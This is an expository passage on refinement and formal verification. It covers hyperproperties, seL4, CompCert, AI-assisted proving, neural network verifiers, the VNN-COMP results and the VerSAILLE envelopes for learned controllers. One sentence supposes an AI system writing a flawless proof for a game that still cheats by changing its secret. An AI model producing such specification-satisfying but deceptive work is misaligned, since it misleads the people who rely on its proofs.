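The specification must also be internally continuous. This means that if it forbids a complete run, either the visible part of the run or some finite portion of the whole run must be enough to show that the run is forbidden. Abadi and Lamport's counterexample is a counter with a hidden flag, fixed at the start, that must be true if the counter eventually stops and false if it never does. No finite portion of a run can show that the flag is wrong. A specification that states only safety properties always meets this condition.

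The theorem has been hard to use in practice. In *Prophecy Made Simple*, Lamport and Merz (2020) report that defining the right prophecy variable was challenging even in simple examples, and that they never managed it for realistic ones. They propose a simpler kind of prophecy variable, which predicts which of a given set of actions will occur next. They apply it to an algorithm in which readers copy a whole array of memory registers while writers keep changing them. The proof needs a prediction because whether a reader's copy counts as coming before or after a particular write can depend on what other writers do later.

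Lamport and Merz also sketch a completeness proof, based on earlier work by Wim Hesselink, that needs none of the three conditions. It works by predicting the entire run at the start. They acknowledge that this only makes an argument about whole runs look state-based, and the resulting states would be too complex for a tool to check.

### What carries over to the implementation

Suppose a system is a set of runs T, and a property of single runs is the set P of runs that have it. The system satisfies the property if T ⊆ P. A refinement T′ contains only runs in T, so T′ ⊆ T ⊆ P, and the refinement satisfies the property too. This argument covers every property of single runs, including liveness properties when the runs are complete. In the machine room, the specification allows the answer "started" only when everyone who entered has left. The version with the head count inherits this guarantee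 without a new proof.

The argument fails for requirements that compare runs with one another. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h, and leaves the choice open. Whatever h is, the possible outputs are 0 and 1, so an observer who knows only what the system might do learns nothing about the secret. Now refine the system so that it always outputs h:

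| Secret bit | Possible outputs before | Possible outputs after |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| h = 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

Every run of the new system is also a run of the old one, so this is a correct refinement, yet the new system reveals the secret completely. We can detect the leak only by comparing runs with different secrets.

Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement of this kind a hyperproperty. A property of single runs is a set of runs, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of systems, each represented by its own set of runs. Besides confidentiality, another example is the requirement that the mean response time over all runs be at most one second. A specification that allows two runs, one taking 0.1 seconds and the other 1.5, meets this requirement because the mean is 0.8. An implementation that always takes 1.5 seconds refines the specification but fails the requirement. A learned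 component's average error rate also depends on many runs together, so refinement does not automatically preserve it.

Refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are closed under subsets, meaning that removing runs from an acceptable system always leaves an acceptable one. One way to protect a secret is therefore to choose a stronger requirement that is closed under subsets, such as observational determinism. Observational determinism requires that two runs that look alike to a public observer at the start continue to look alike. The original system with the secret bit already fails this requirement, because its public output can vary between runs that start out looking alike.

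Observational determinism also has the practical advantage that two finite runs are enough to show a violation. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if k runs are always enough to expose a violation, we can run k copies of the system side by side and treat the requirement as an ordinary safety property of the combination. We can then prove that property with an invariant. But some confidentiality requirements hold only if certain extra runs exist, so that an observer cannot tell which secret was involved, and refinement may remove those runs. Observational determinism can also be too strict for systems that need some visible variation, for example because of scheduling.

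Other researchers keep the weaker requirement and restrict refinement. Mantel (2001) defines refinement operators that preserve information-flow properties, so developers need not prove them again after every step. Morgan (2009) describes the basic difficulty as a paradox. In the classical theory, replacing a secret that can have two values with one that can have only one value counts as an improvement. Morgan's Shadow Semantics tracks the values a hidden variable might still have, given what an observer has seen. Hoang et al. explain that an implementation must then do what the specification requires without revealing more about the hidden variables than the specification does.

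This stricter notion must also cover data that the specification doesn't contain. *A Case Study in Information Flow Refinement for Low Level Systems* examines a separation kernel, a small operating system that keeps programs isolated from each other. New variables in the implementation can create side channels, so each refinement step requires a proof that an observer gains no knowledge that was unavailable in the abstract model.

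The pop-refinement method from Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* narrows a set of candidate programs until one is left, rather than narrowing the set of runs that one system may have. The initial requirement is a condition on programs, so it can include a hyperproperty. Every later condition must imply the initial requirement.

Linearizability, the usual correctness condition for data that several processes share, has a similar problem with probabilities. It requires each operation to appear to happen at a single instant, but it does not preserve some probability distributions, as Attiya and Enea (2019) discuss in *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context*. A program that flips coins may behave differently when a linearizable implementation replaces an object with truly instantaneous operations. Their remedy is again a stronger notion of refinement.

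### seL4: a kernel with 200,000 lines of proof

The largest test of the method on ordinary software is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory, communication and access rights. An error in the microkernel can undermine everything that runs on top of it. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a proof that connects an abstract specification to the kernel's C code and is checked by the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

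The original proof has three layers. The abstract specification defines what each kernel call may do and leaves many choices open. The executable specification, which the team derived from a prototype written in Haskell, fixes the data structures and algorithms. The C code adds the low-level details and optimisations. One refinement proof links the abstract specification to the executable one, and another links the executable specification to the C code. Together, the two proofs show that the abstract specification permits every behaviour of the C code.

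The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it, says the proof covers 7,500 lines of the C and takes about 200,000 lines of Isabelle script. That is roughly 27 lines of proof per verified line of code. Design, documentation, implementation and verification together took about 25 person-years, although this includes research and tools that a second project could reuse.

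Klein and colleagues assume that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware are correct. A fault in any of these could make the running kernel misbehave without contradicting the theorem. Later work reduced these assumptions, and the seL4 project now describes a chain of proofs that extends to the binary code, which the processor executes instead of the C code.

Confidentiality was also a problem for the kernel. In 2013, Toby Murray and colleagues proved that seL4 can prevent unwanted information flow, stating the requirement in a form that refinement preserves. They first had to remove choices from the abstract specification, such as those made by the scheduler, because an implementation might have settled them in a way that depended on a secret. Their theorem does not cover channels outside the model, such as how long an operation takes.

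A proof of this size also needs maintenance. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report that the team kept the proof up to date for almost a decade while the kernel's requirements, design and code changed. Moving the kernel to new hardware can also require proof work, though much less than it used to. In an abstract for the 2025 seL4 Summit, Klein reports that the proportion of Arm platforms with a verified version rose from 13% to 90% in a year. The proofs held for one new platform without any work from proof engineers.

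### CompCert: when the target has only one behaviour

The code a compiler produces has to refine the source program, whatever program it is given. CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed, translates most of the C language into assembly code through a series of intermediate languages. For the verified passes, a proof in the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) shows that if the compiler produces code, that code behaves as the source program permits. The guarantee applies to source programs whose behaviour C defines, which excludes programs that read beyond the end of an array, for example.

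Refinement requires every behaviour of the assembly code to be a behaviour of the source program. Proving this directly for each compiler pass is awkward, because one source step may become several machine steps, and the machine states between them may have no matching source state. It is more natural to follow the source program and show that the generated code can match each of its steps.

Compiler researchers also use the term "forward simulation", but they mean forward from source to target, so the specification moves first, whereas in the relational definition above the implementation does. On its own, the compiler version proves the wrong inclusion, because it shows that the target can do what the source does, but the target might also do other things.

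Determinism closes this gap. Suppose the source program has a behaviour b for some inputs. The simulation shows that the assembly code can also produce b. Since the assembly language is deterministic, b is the code's only behaviour for those inputs, so the assembly code does only what the source allows. C leaves some choices open, such as the order in which parts of an expression run, so CompCert fixes these choices early, and that step is justified separately.

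In 2011 an independent team, Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr, published the results of testing CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs and looks for disagreements between compilers. They found errors in every compiler they tried. The wrong translations they found in CompCert came from its front end, which had no proof at the time. The formal model of the PowerPC processor also left out a limit on the size of certain numbers inside instructions, so CompCert could generate instructions that the assembler rejected. About six processor-years of testing found no wrong translations in the verified middle part of CompCert, though the corresponding part of the other compilers had many errors.

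The errors were therefore in parts of the system that the theorem did not cover, or where its description of the hardware was incomplete. This is good evidence that such a proof works in practice, and it also shows where to look for the remaining faults.

### What AI has changed about the cost

For a long time, the main objection to proofs like these was the effort they required. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that turning mathematical arguments into machine-checked proofs has always required "enormous human effort". AI systems are well suited to this work because the proof assistant checks every step they suggest, so even many wrong guesses waste only computing time.

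Automated proof of seL4's theorems has improved quickly. In the Selene study, GPT-4 proved about 27% of 340 selected theorems on average. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (OSDI 2026) reports a success rate of up to 77.6% on a different seL4 benchmark. Its system trains language models on pairs of proof states and next steps. Isabelle's tools then repair steps that the checker rejects, rank the remaining goals, and prove easy ones when the search stalls. The system does much better than Sledgehammer, Isabelle's standard automatic prover, does alone.

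These percentages do not translate directly into person-years saved. The benchmark theorems come from finished projects, in which people had already written the specification, chosen the retrieve relation, found the invariants and divided the argument into lemmas, so the benchmark leaves out the work of deciding what to prove. Proving three quarters of the lemmas automatically saves a great deal of labour, but the remaining ones may take the most work.

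As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to specify takes up a larger share of the effort. A proof assistant can reject a false proof, however persuasively a model presents it, but it will accept a correct proof of the wrong specification. For example, an AI system could write a flawless refinement proof for a Mastermind game that still cheats by changing its secret.

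## Checking a network through simpler over-approximations

For seL4, people designed an abstract model and proved that the code refined it. A neural network verifier instead computes an abstract model from the network's weights and uses it to check the postcondition for every permitted input. The verifier discards the model once it has an answer.

### Interval bounds

The simplest abstract model keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units and this output:

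```
y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)
```

The output equals the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. An interval calculation goes through the network one unit at a time:

```
 x in [−1, 1]   so   ReLU(x)  in [0, 1]
−x in [−1, 1]   so   ReLU(−x) in [0, 1]
                so   y        in [0, 2]
```

The result is sound, because every actual output lies between 0 and 2. But if the postcondition is y ≤ 1.5, the calculation raises a false alarm, because the intervals do not record that both units receive the same input. For y to be 2, both units would have to produce 1, so x would have to be 1 and −1 at once.

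Splitting the input range at 0 solves the problem. For x in [−1, 0], the first unit always produces 0 and the second produces at most 1, so y is at most 1. For x in [0, 1], the second unit always produces 0 and the first produces at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two halves cover the whole range, so y ≤ 1.5 holds for every input.

Splitting the inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving the range of each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network gives 32 boxes to check. Doing the same for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit gives 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. Intervals also get looser in deeper networks, because each layer starts from the previous layer's overestimates.

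### Bounding with straight lines

The leading verifiers also track how each value depends on the input. Let z be the weighted sum entering a ReLU unit, with lower bound l and upper bound u. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit may output either z or 0, and researchers call it unstable. The verifier replaces an unstable unit with the region between two straight lines. The upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. The graph of ReLU bends at 0 but stays between these lines for every z from l to u.

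In the example, both sums lie between −1 and 1, so the upper lines give:

```
ReLU(x)  ≤ ( x + 1) / 2
ReLU(−x) ≤ (−x + 1) / 2
y        ≤ 1
```

When we add the first two lines, x cancels. This proves the postcondition without any splitting, and even gives the exact maximum.

In larger networks the lines usually leave a gap, and the verifier then splits on units instead of inputs. It treats z ≥ 0 and z < 0 as separate cases. The unit is linear in each case, so it causes no error. The verifier drops the cases it can prove and keeps splitting the rest, which is called branch and bound. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, but a good bound settles many of them at once.

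### The refinement loop

Clarke and colleagues' counterexample-guided refinement, which split the merged state of the traffic light, carries over to networks as follows:

1. Abstract: build an over-approximation of the network.
2. Check: look for a violation of the postcondition in this model. If there is none, the loop ends with a proof.
3. Test: run the real network on the input that caused the violation. If the real output also violates the postcondition, the loop ends with a genuine counterexample.
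4. Refine: otherwise, make the model more precise and check again.

Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, argue that branch and bound is already a loop of this kind, but that verifiers make poor use of the false counterexample. Common rules choose which unit to split by the width of its range or its average influence. They give an example with two unstable units that affect the output equally:

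| | Range of z | z at the false counterexample | Upper line | True ReLU value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | −2 to 18 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Unit B | −4 to 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A rule based on range width would split A, although B contributes twice the error. Li and colleagues instead measure the error at the false counterexample and weight it by the unit's influence on the bound. On a deep network that classifies small photographs, this cut the average number of branches from 1,699 to 8. On a wider network, the typical case needed slightly fewer branches, but a few hard cases needed so many more that the average rose from about 33,500 to 52,900.

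### Merging units

Another way to simplify a network is to make it smaller. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) consider networks with a single output and postconditions of the form y ≤ c. Adding a few units to the network converts many other conditions to this form. They aim to build a smaller network whose output is never below that of the original, so if the smaller network's output never exceeds c, neither does the original's. Conditions from physics often multiply variables together, and for those the Mosaic algorithm, implemented in N3V, breaks the problem into pieces that ordinary verifiers can handle.

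Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, give a small example. The input x lies between 20 and 21, and the postcondition is y ≤ 800:

```
original:  y = 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x)  = 34x    at most 714
merged:    y = 7·ReLU(10x)              = 70x    at most 1470
```

The merged unit takes the larger of the two incoming weights, 10 and 1, and the sum of the two outgoing weights, 3 and 4. The merged network's output is therefore at least as large as the original's.

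This works because increasing either hidden unit increases the output. In a deeper network, one unit may push some later units up and others down, so increasing it could raise or lower the output. Elboher and colleagues therefore prepare the network first. They replace each hidden unit with two copies, one that keeps the positive outgoing weights and one that keeps the negative ones. Then, working backwards from the output, they split the copies again until increasing each unit can only raise the output or only lower it. Every copy keeps all the original unit's incoming weights, so the prepared network computes the same function, with at most four times as many hidden units.

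Two units in the same layer can now merge if their outgoing weights have the same sign and they move the output in the same direction. The merged unit takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights if the units raise the output, and the smaller if they lower it. Each of its outgoing weights is the sum of the corresponding pair. Repeating this as often as possible leaves at most four units in each hidden layer.

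The rule assumes that incoming values are never negative, which is true of the outputs of other ReLU units. It would fail on the network that computes the absolute value of x. Merging its two units gives 2·ReLU(x), which is 0 at x = −1, where the real output is 1. Shifting the input range to start at 0, and adjusting the constant inside each unit to match, avoids the problem.

Undoing a merge is simple because the merged weights depend only on which original units are in each group, not on the order of the merges. The verifier takes one unit out of its group and recalculates the weights from the original network. The new output lies between the original network's output and the coarser model's. The loop never merges units again, so it ends by the time every unit is separate.

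To choose which unit to remove from a group, the verifier compares each original unit with its group on the false counterexample. It scores each unit by multiplying the difference in an incoming weight by the difference in value. In one of the paper's examples, three units with the values 1, 4 and 2 belong to a group with the value 4. Their scores are 9, 0 and 4, so the verifier removes the first unit, which has the highest score.

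Elboher and colleagues tested the method on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 hidden units, using the verifier Marabou with a limit of 20 hours per query. On 90 queries about the advice for distant aircraft, Marabou solved 35 alone and 58 with merging. On the queries that both versions solved, merging reduced the median time from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. The final networks for these queries had 385 units on average, more than the original 310 (including inputs and outputs), because the method increases the number of units before merging them.

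Merging did less well on 900 robustness queries, which test whether small changes to an input can change the advice. Marabou alone solved 893, while the version with merging solved only 805, though it was usually far faster on those 805. Repeated refinement could take longer than checking the original network.

### Changing the question along with the network

Cohen and colleagues' example shows how refinement can waste effort. At x = 20, the merged network outputs 1400, which exceeds the limit of 800, but the original outputs only 680. The loop detects the false alarm and separates the two units again, so it ends up checking the original network anyway.

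CEGARETTE also adjusts the limit. The merged network never produces less than 1400 and the original never more than 714, so the merged output is always higher by at least 686. To show that the original output stays at or below 800, it is enough to prove that the merged output stays at or below 800 + 686 = 1486. The merged network's maximum is 1470, so the proof succeeds on the smaller network.

The method saves no work in this tiny example, because finding the 686 required the original network's maximum of 714, which already proves the postcondition. It saves work only when calculating a useful lower limit on the difference takes less computation than calculating the answer itself. On ACAS Xu and on networks that recognise handwritten digits, Cohen and colleagues report that the method solved significantly more queries within the time limit and needed far fewer refinement steps.

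### Merging units that behave alike

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) merges units that behave similarly, whereas the merging rules so far use weights and the direction of each unit's effect. It runs the network on a set of sample inputs and records each unit's values. A standard clustering algorithm then groups units in the same layer that have similar records. Each group is replaced by one of its units, which keeps its own incoming weights and takes the sum of the group's outgoing weights.

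Merging two units that have identical values on every sample changes nothing on those samples. If their values are only close, the merged network's output may be slightly too high or too low, so it does not automatically bound the original's. Ashok and colleagues calculate how far this error can spread through the layers, and can transfer a robustness proof to the original network if the units in each group have close enough values. In some experiments this reduced verification times from thousands of seconds to hundreds. However, the error limits start from the sampled inputs, and units that agree on every sample may still differ elsewhere.

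Linear abstraction extends the idea by replacing a unit with a weighted sum of several others, so the verifier can remove a unit even if no single other unit resembles it. If one unit's value is always twice a second unit's plus a third's, the verifier can remove the first unit and then add double its outgoing weights to the second unit's and its original outgoing weights to the third's.

The verification toolbox CORA can merge similar units without relying on samples. As Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, it first computes interval bounds for every unit over the whole input region. Suppose a unit always lies between 2 and 2.1 and feeds the next layer with weight 3. CORA can delete the unit and add the interval [6, 6.3] to the next layer's input instead. The smaller network produces a set of outputs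 that always contains the original network's output.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) applies merging to a different task, finding a subset of input features that fixes a network's classification even when the other features vary. Its refinement step may merge only units that were already merged in the coarser network. Regrouping the units from scratch could produce a larger network with some possible outputs outside the coarser network's output set, so the larger network would not be a true refinement.

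### Present scale

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Seven tools completed the 2025 competition, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists α,β-CROWN as the winner. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and runs on graphics processors.

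α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, when thirteen tools took part. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came a close second with 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

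Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks, many of them in a few seconds. The queries and hardware differ from those of 2019, but these networks are no longer very hard to verify. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of these properties allow changes to only one pixel, and others to all 150,528 input values.

The number of parameters therefore does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. A small input region leaves few units unstable, and training can make a network easier to verify. Even so, Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers, trained for provable robustness, on which α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 properties within 1,000 seconds each. On a selection of 60 properties that included many of the hardest, it solved 38. It also proved only 123 of 200 properties of two small vision transformers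 with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, keeps the same most likely next token when the numbers that represent the input change slightly. The method certified 40% of 50 samples for changes of up to 0.002. These certificates are weaker than a sound proof because the method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor that was chosen by testing. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% of the samples, but some of those certificates were false. A factor of 2 removed the false certificates that testing had found.

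### Checking the verifiers

A sound method can still have a faulty implementation. In the 2026 main track, Ladner and colleagues count 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT (which came fourth), 58 for nnenum, one for α,β-CROWN and none for Vibecheck.

The competition cannot find every false proof, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer. If two tools disagree, the organisers accept the reported violation if its counterexample works on the real network, so a false proof is penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, only samples a network's outputs and optimises from there. Its developer acknowledges that its "property holds" answers are unsound, yet it received full marks on two benchmarks.

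On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, could prove only 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. ACT may have a better method, but the competition results cannot confirm this. Kaulen and colleagues note that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers, because its designers had removed most of the images for which an attack succeeded.

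Rounding also adds uncertainty. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample to meet the conditions exactly before it can overturn another tool's proof.

A better safeguard is for the verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Elboher, Isac and colleagues show how to do this when the verifier has worked on a smaller network. They divide the proof into two parts:

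```
if the abstract network satisfies the specification, so does the original
the abstract network satisfies the specification
-------------------------------------------------------------------------
the original network satisfies the specification
```

A refined program inherits the properties of its specification by the same reasoning. Marabou can already produce proofs about ordinary networks, so the new work is in proving the first line, which requires showing that the intervals cover everything the deleted units could have contributed. The abstract network must also be converted to an ordinary one, because it produces sets instead of single outputs.

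Marabou's proofs can grow exponentially with the number of units, so a smaller network should give a much shorter proof. The verifier also spends no time producing the proof until it has established the result. The 2025 paper presents only the framework and leaves the implementation and measurements for later. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Why a merged unit has no name

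In this argument, the abstract network plays the role that the specification plays in data refinement, but it cannot also state what the system should do in terms people understand. Jones's set of words had a meaning before anyone wrote the program, whereas the merged unit is derived from the network itself, and its incoming weight of 10 and outgoing weight of 7 are there only to make the output large enough.

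Merging can preserve meaning. The traffic light's merged state still had a sensible name, "go", because green and yellow already had names. Ashok and colleagues point out that a program's state consists of variables with values, whereas a unit has no such inner structure, so they group units by measured behaviour. If two units behave alike on a thousand images of digits, one of them is probably redundant for those images, but we still don't know what either represents.

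The groups can also change with the property being proved. In the 2019 method, the direction of a unit's effect depends on the output that encodes the postcondition. An ACAS Xu unit may raise that output for a rule about "clear of conflict" and lower it for a rule about turning left, so it would belong to different groups in the two proofs. A retrieve function, by contrast, has to give a state the same meaning whichever operation comes next. To get an abstract model in readable terms, someone has to choose the terms first, for example by building an interpretable stand-in for the network and proving how far the two can differ.

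## Proving that a learned controller stays within a verified envelope

A network that keeps a car at a safe distance from the car in front might take the gap and the closing speed as inputs and return an acceleration. A safety engineer would write the specification using the same quantities, so the retrieve function is the identity, or at most a change of units. Among learned components, refinement has had its clearest success with controllers of this kind.

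Checking single outputs is still not enough, because a collision results from many decisions and the motion between them. Closed-loop verifiers therefore calculate, one time step at a time, which states the network and the vehicle can reach together. Their over-approximations grow over successive steps. Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, notes that this limits the guarantees in practice to seconds at most, which makes them of little use for a flight of several hours.

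*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduces a two-step method called VerSAILLE. An engineer first proves, without reference to any network, that a set of actions is safe for an unlimited time. A network verifier then checks that the network always chooses from this set.

### An envelope for braking

A control envelope is a nondeterministic controller that lists, for each situation, all the actions proved safe. It serves as the specification. VerSAILLE uses envelopes written in differential dynamic logic, whose programs can contain both ordinary assignments and differential equations. To express a free choice within limits, a program assigns an arbitrary value and then tests it, a pattern that *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) also uses for envelopes. The proof assistant for this logic is KeYmaera X. For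 the car, the claim to prove has this form:

```
initial condition  →  [ (controller ; motion)* ]  gap > 0
```

The star means that control and motion alternate any number of times, and the square brackets mean that the gap is positive after every possible run. A run may end at any moment, so the claim also covers the time between decisions.

Teuber and colleagues use adaptive cruise control as their running example, and a version with only two actions is enough to show the method. Let g be the gap and w the closing speed. Full braking reduces w by b every second, and the controller makes a decision at least every T seconds. The envelope is:

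```
brake:  always permitted
coast:  permitted if  g > w·T + w²/(2b)
```

The term w²/(2b) is the braking distance, and w·T is the distance the car loses by coasting until the next decision.

The invariant is g > w²/(2b), which means the car still has room to stop. During full braking, the gap and the braking distance shrink at the same rate, so the margin stays the same. During coasting, the braking distance doesn't change and the gap shrinks by at most w·T, which the condition allows for. Both actions therefore preserve the invariant, however many decisions the controller makes, and the invariant implies that the gap is positive.

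Suppose the closing speed is 10 m/s, full braking is 5 m/s² and the control period is 0.5 seconds. The car needs 10 m to stop and loses 5 m by coasting for one period, so coasting is safe only if the gap exceeds 15 m.

### From the envelope to a question about the network

Suppose training produces a network that coasts whenever the gap in metres exceeds 1.4 times the closing speed in m/s, and otherwise brakes. At a closing speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 14.5 m, it coasts. Half a second later, the gap is 9.5 m and the car needs 10 m to stop. Even if the car then brakes fully, it hits the car in front at about 2.2 m/s, roughly two seconds after the decision to coast.

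To catch the decision itself, VerSAILLE uses ModelPlex, a technique that derives a monitor formula from the envelope. The monitor compares the values before and after a decision and is true only if the envelope permits that decision. In this example, it is true if the network brakes or if g > w·T + w²/(2b). A verifier then searches for an input x that satisfies:

```
invariant(x)  and not  monitor(x, network(x))
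```

An input with a gap of 14.5 m satisfies this query. The invariant is true because the gap is more than 10 m, and the monitor is false because the network coasts even though the gap is less than 15 m. The verifier can reject the network without calculating the crash.

If a sound verifier proves that no input satisfies the query, then by a theorem of Teuber and colleagues, the envelope's guarantee also holds for the network for an unlimited time. To state this precisely, they describe the network as a program in the same logic. The program picks arbitrary output values and keeps them only if they match the network's outputs. The proof is by induction over decisions. If the invariant holds before a decision, it also holds afterward, because the network does something the envelope allows, and the engineer has already proved that everything the envelope allows preserves the invariant.

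This is the result rule of data refinement, with the identity as the retrieve function. The domain rule is trivial because a network produces an output for every input. As with the machine room's list, the invariant excludes states that would make the proof fail but that a correct controller never reaches. For example, if the gap is 3 m at a closing speed of 10 m/s, no action can prevent a crash.

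The engineer can also restrict the query to the range of values the network was trained on, but the guarantee then applies only to runs that stay within that range. For example, the rule with the factor 1.4 is safe for closing speeds up to 9 m/s, where the required gap of 4.5 + 8.1 = 12.6 m is exactly 1.4 times the speed.

A controller can stay inside its envelope without being useful. For example, a network that always brakes passes the cruise-control check. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026), which deals with open-source driving software, therefore includes a safety proof and a liveness proof, the latter showing that some control strategy brings the vehicle to its target. A network would not inherit the liveness result by refinement, because it could take only permitted actions and still never take the ones that lead to the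 target.

### Conditions with squares in them

Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but braking distance depends on the square of the speed. Monitor formulas also combine many cases with "and" and "or", while a verifier expects one simple input region with a list of unsafe outputs. For such queries, Teuber and colleagues developed the Mosaic algorithm and its implementation, N3V. The algorithm has four steps:

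1. It adds straight-line upper and lower bounds for each nonlinear condition, and keeps the original condition for later.
2. It divides the input space into regions that don't overlap, each with its own list of unsafe outputs in linear form.
3. It runs an existing verifier on each region. When this finds a counterexample, Mosaic extends it to the surrounding region in which no ReLU unit switches between passing and blocking, so that the network is a single linear function there.
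4. It asks an SMT solver whether any point in that region violates the original nonlinear condition.

The braking rule shows why the last step matters, since only the exact condition can distinguish a false alarm from a real one. For closing speeds w from 0 to 10 m/s, w² is at most 10w, so coasting is safe if the gap exceeds 1.5 times the speed. The linear check raises an alarm whenever the network coasts with a smaller gap. At 5 m/s and 7.2 m, the network coasts because 7.2 is more than 1.4 × 5, and the check raises an alarm because 7.2 is less than 1.5 × 5. This alarm is false because the exact condition requires only 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 m. The alarm at 10 m/s and 14.5 m is real because the exact condition requires 15 m at that speed.

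If the range stops at 9 m/s, the straight-line bound is w² ≤ 9w, and the linear check alone proves the rule safe. Tighter ranges and more line segments can reduce false alarms, though more segments create more regions to check.

In the last step, the SMT solver receives one linear function rather than the whole network. This function has as many free variables as the network has inputs, often only two or three. This makes Mosaic complete as well as sound for networks built from linear pieces.

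Dividing the input space first also saves much work. In one aircraft case, a simple expansion of the formula could produce 39 trillion combinations of conditions, whereas Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries.

On a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 units, N3V took 87 seconds to show that about 3% of the inputs led to unsafe actions. Teuber and colleagues then retrained the network twice, each time starting about 13% of the training runs inside the unsafe regions. N3V proved the new network safe in 124 seconds, except at gaps below 0.08 m, where an emergency braking system could take over. General SMT solvers, given the same networks, ran out of time or memory or returned "unknown". The best result from a closed-loop verifier took 711 seconds and proved safety for 0.1 seconds over 0.009% of the states.

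### Advice to avoid a collision in the air

Teuber and colleagues tested VerSAILLE mainly on a set of networks for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing. The networks advise a pilot to climb, to descend or to avoid one of these, and their advice depends on what the system advised before. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 ReLU units. Jeannin and colleagues had already proved an envelope safe for this problem, so Teuber and colleagues could reuse it.

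They considered intruding aircraft in level flight, at a relative height of up to 8,000 feet and between 6 and 40 seconds before a possible near-collision. N3V examined the full range of inputs for each previous advisory:

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
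| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

The hours reported for the unsafe cases include the time spent listing every counterexample region. Finding the first region took between about two and a half minutes and 83 minutes. In one example, the system has advised the pilot to climb, but the network then advises a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. A near-collision that the aircraft could have avoided follows six seconds later.

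The proof for "do not climb" depended on Mosaic's last step, the exact check that makes the method complete, because the linear approximations alone produced false counterexamples.

The two positive results, out of eight cases, do not show that the whole system is safe. The study ignores "clear of conflict" advice, so it would not detect a network that gives this advice too early. When the intruder is climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples even after "do not climb" and "do not descend". The advice can also change during an encounter. If the system moves from "do not climb" to "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", the next decision belongs to one of the unsafe cases.

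The thousands of regions also do not indicate how often the networks would cause a near-collision, because a region may be tiny or pilots may almost never encounter it. Estimating that frequency would require knowing how often each situation occurs in real traffic.

### Good test results and failed proofs

Ordinary testing tends to miss rare situations. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind, and it flew 30,000 time steps without a crash. N3V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The training and the test had both used uniformly random turbulence, which hardly ever produces the sequences of gusts that cause a crash.

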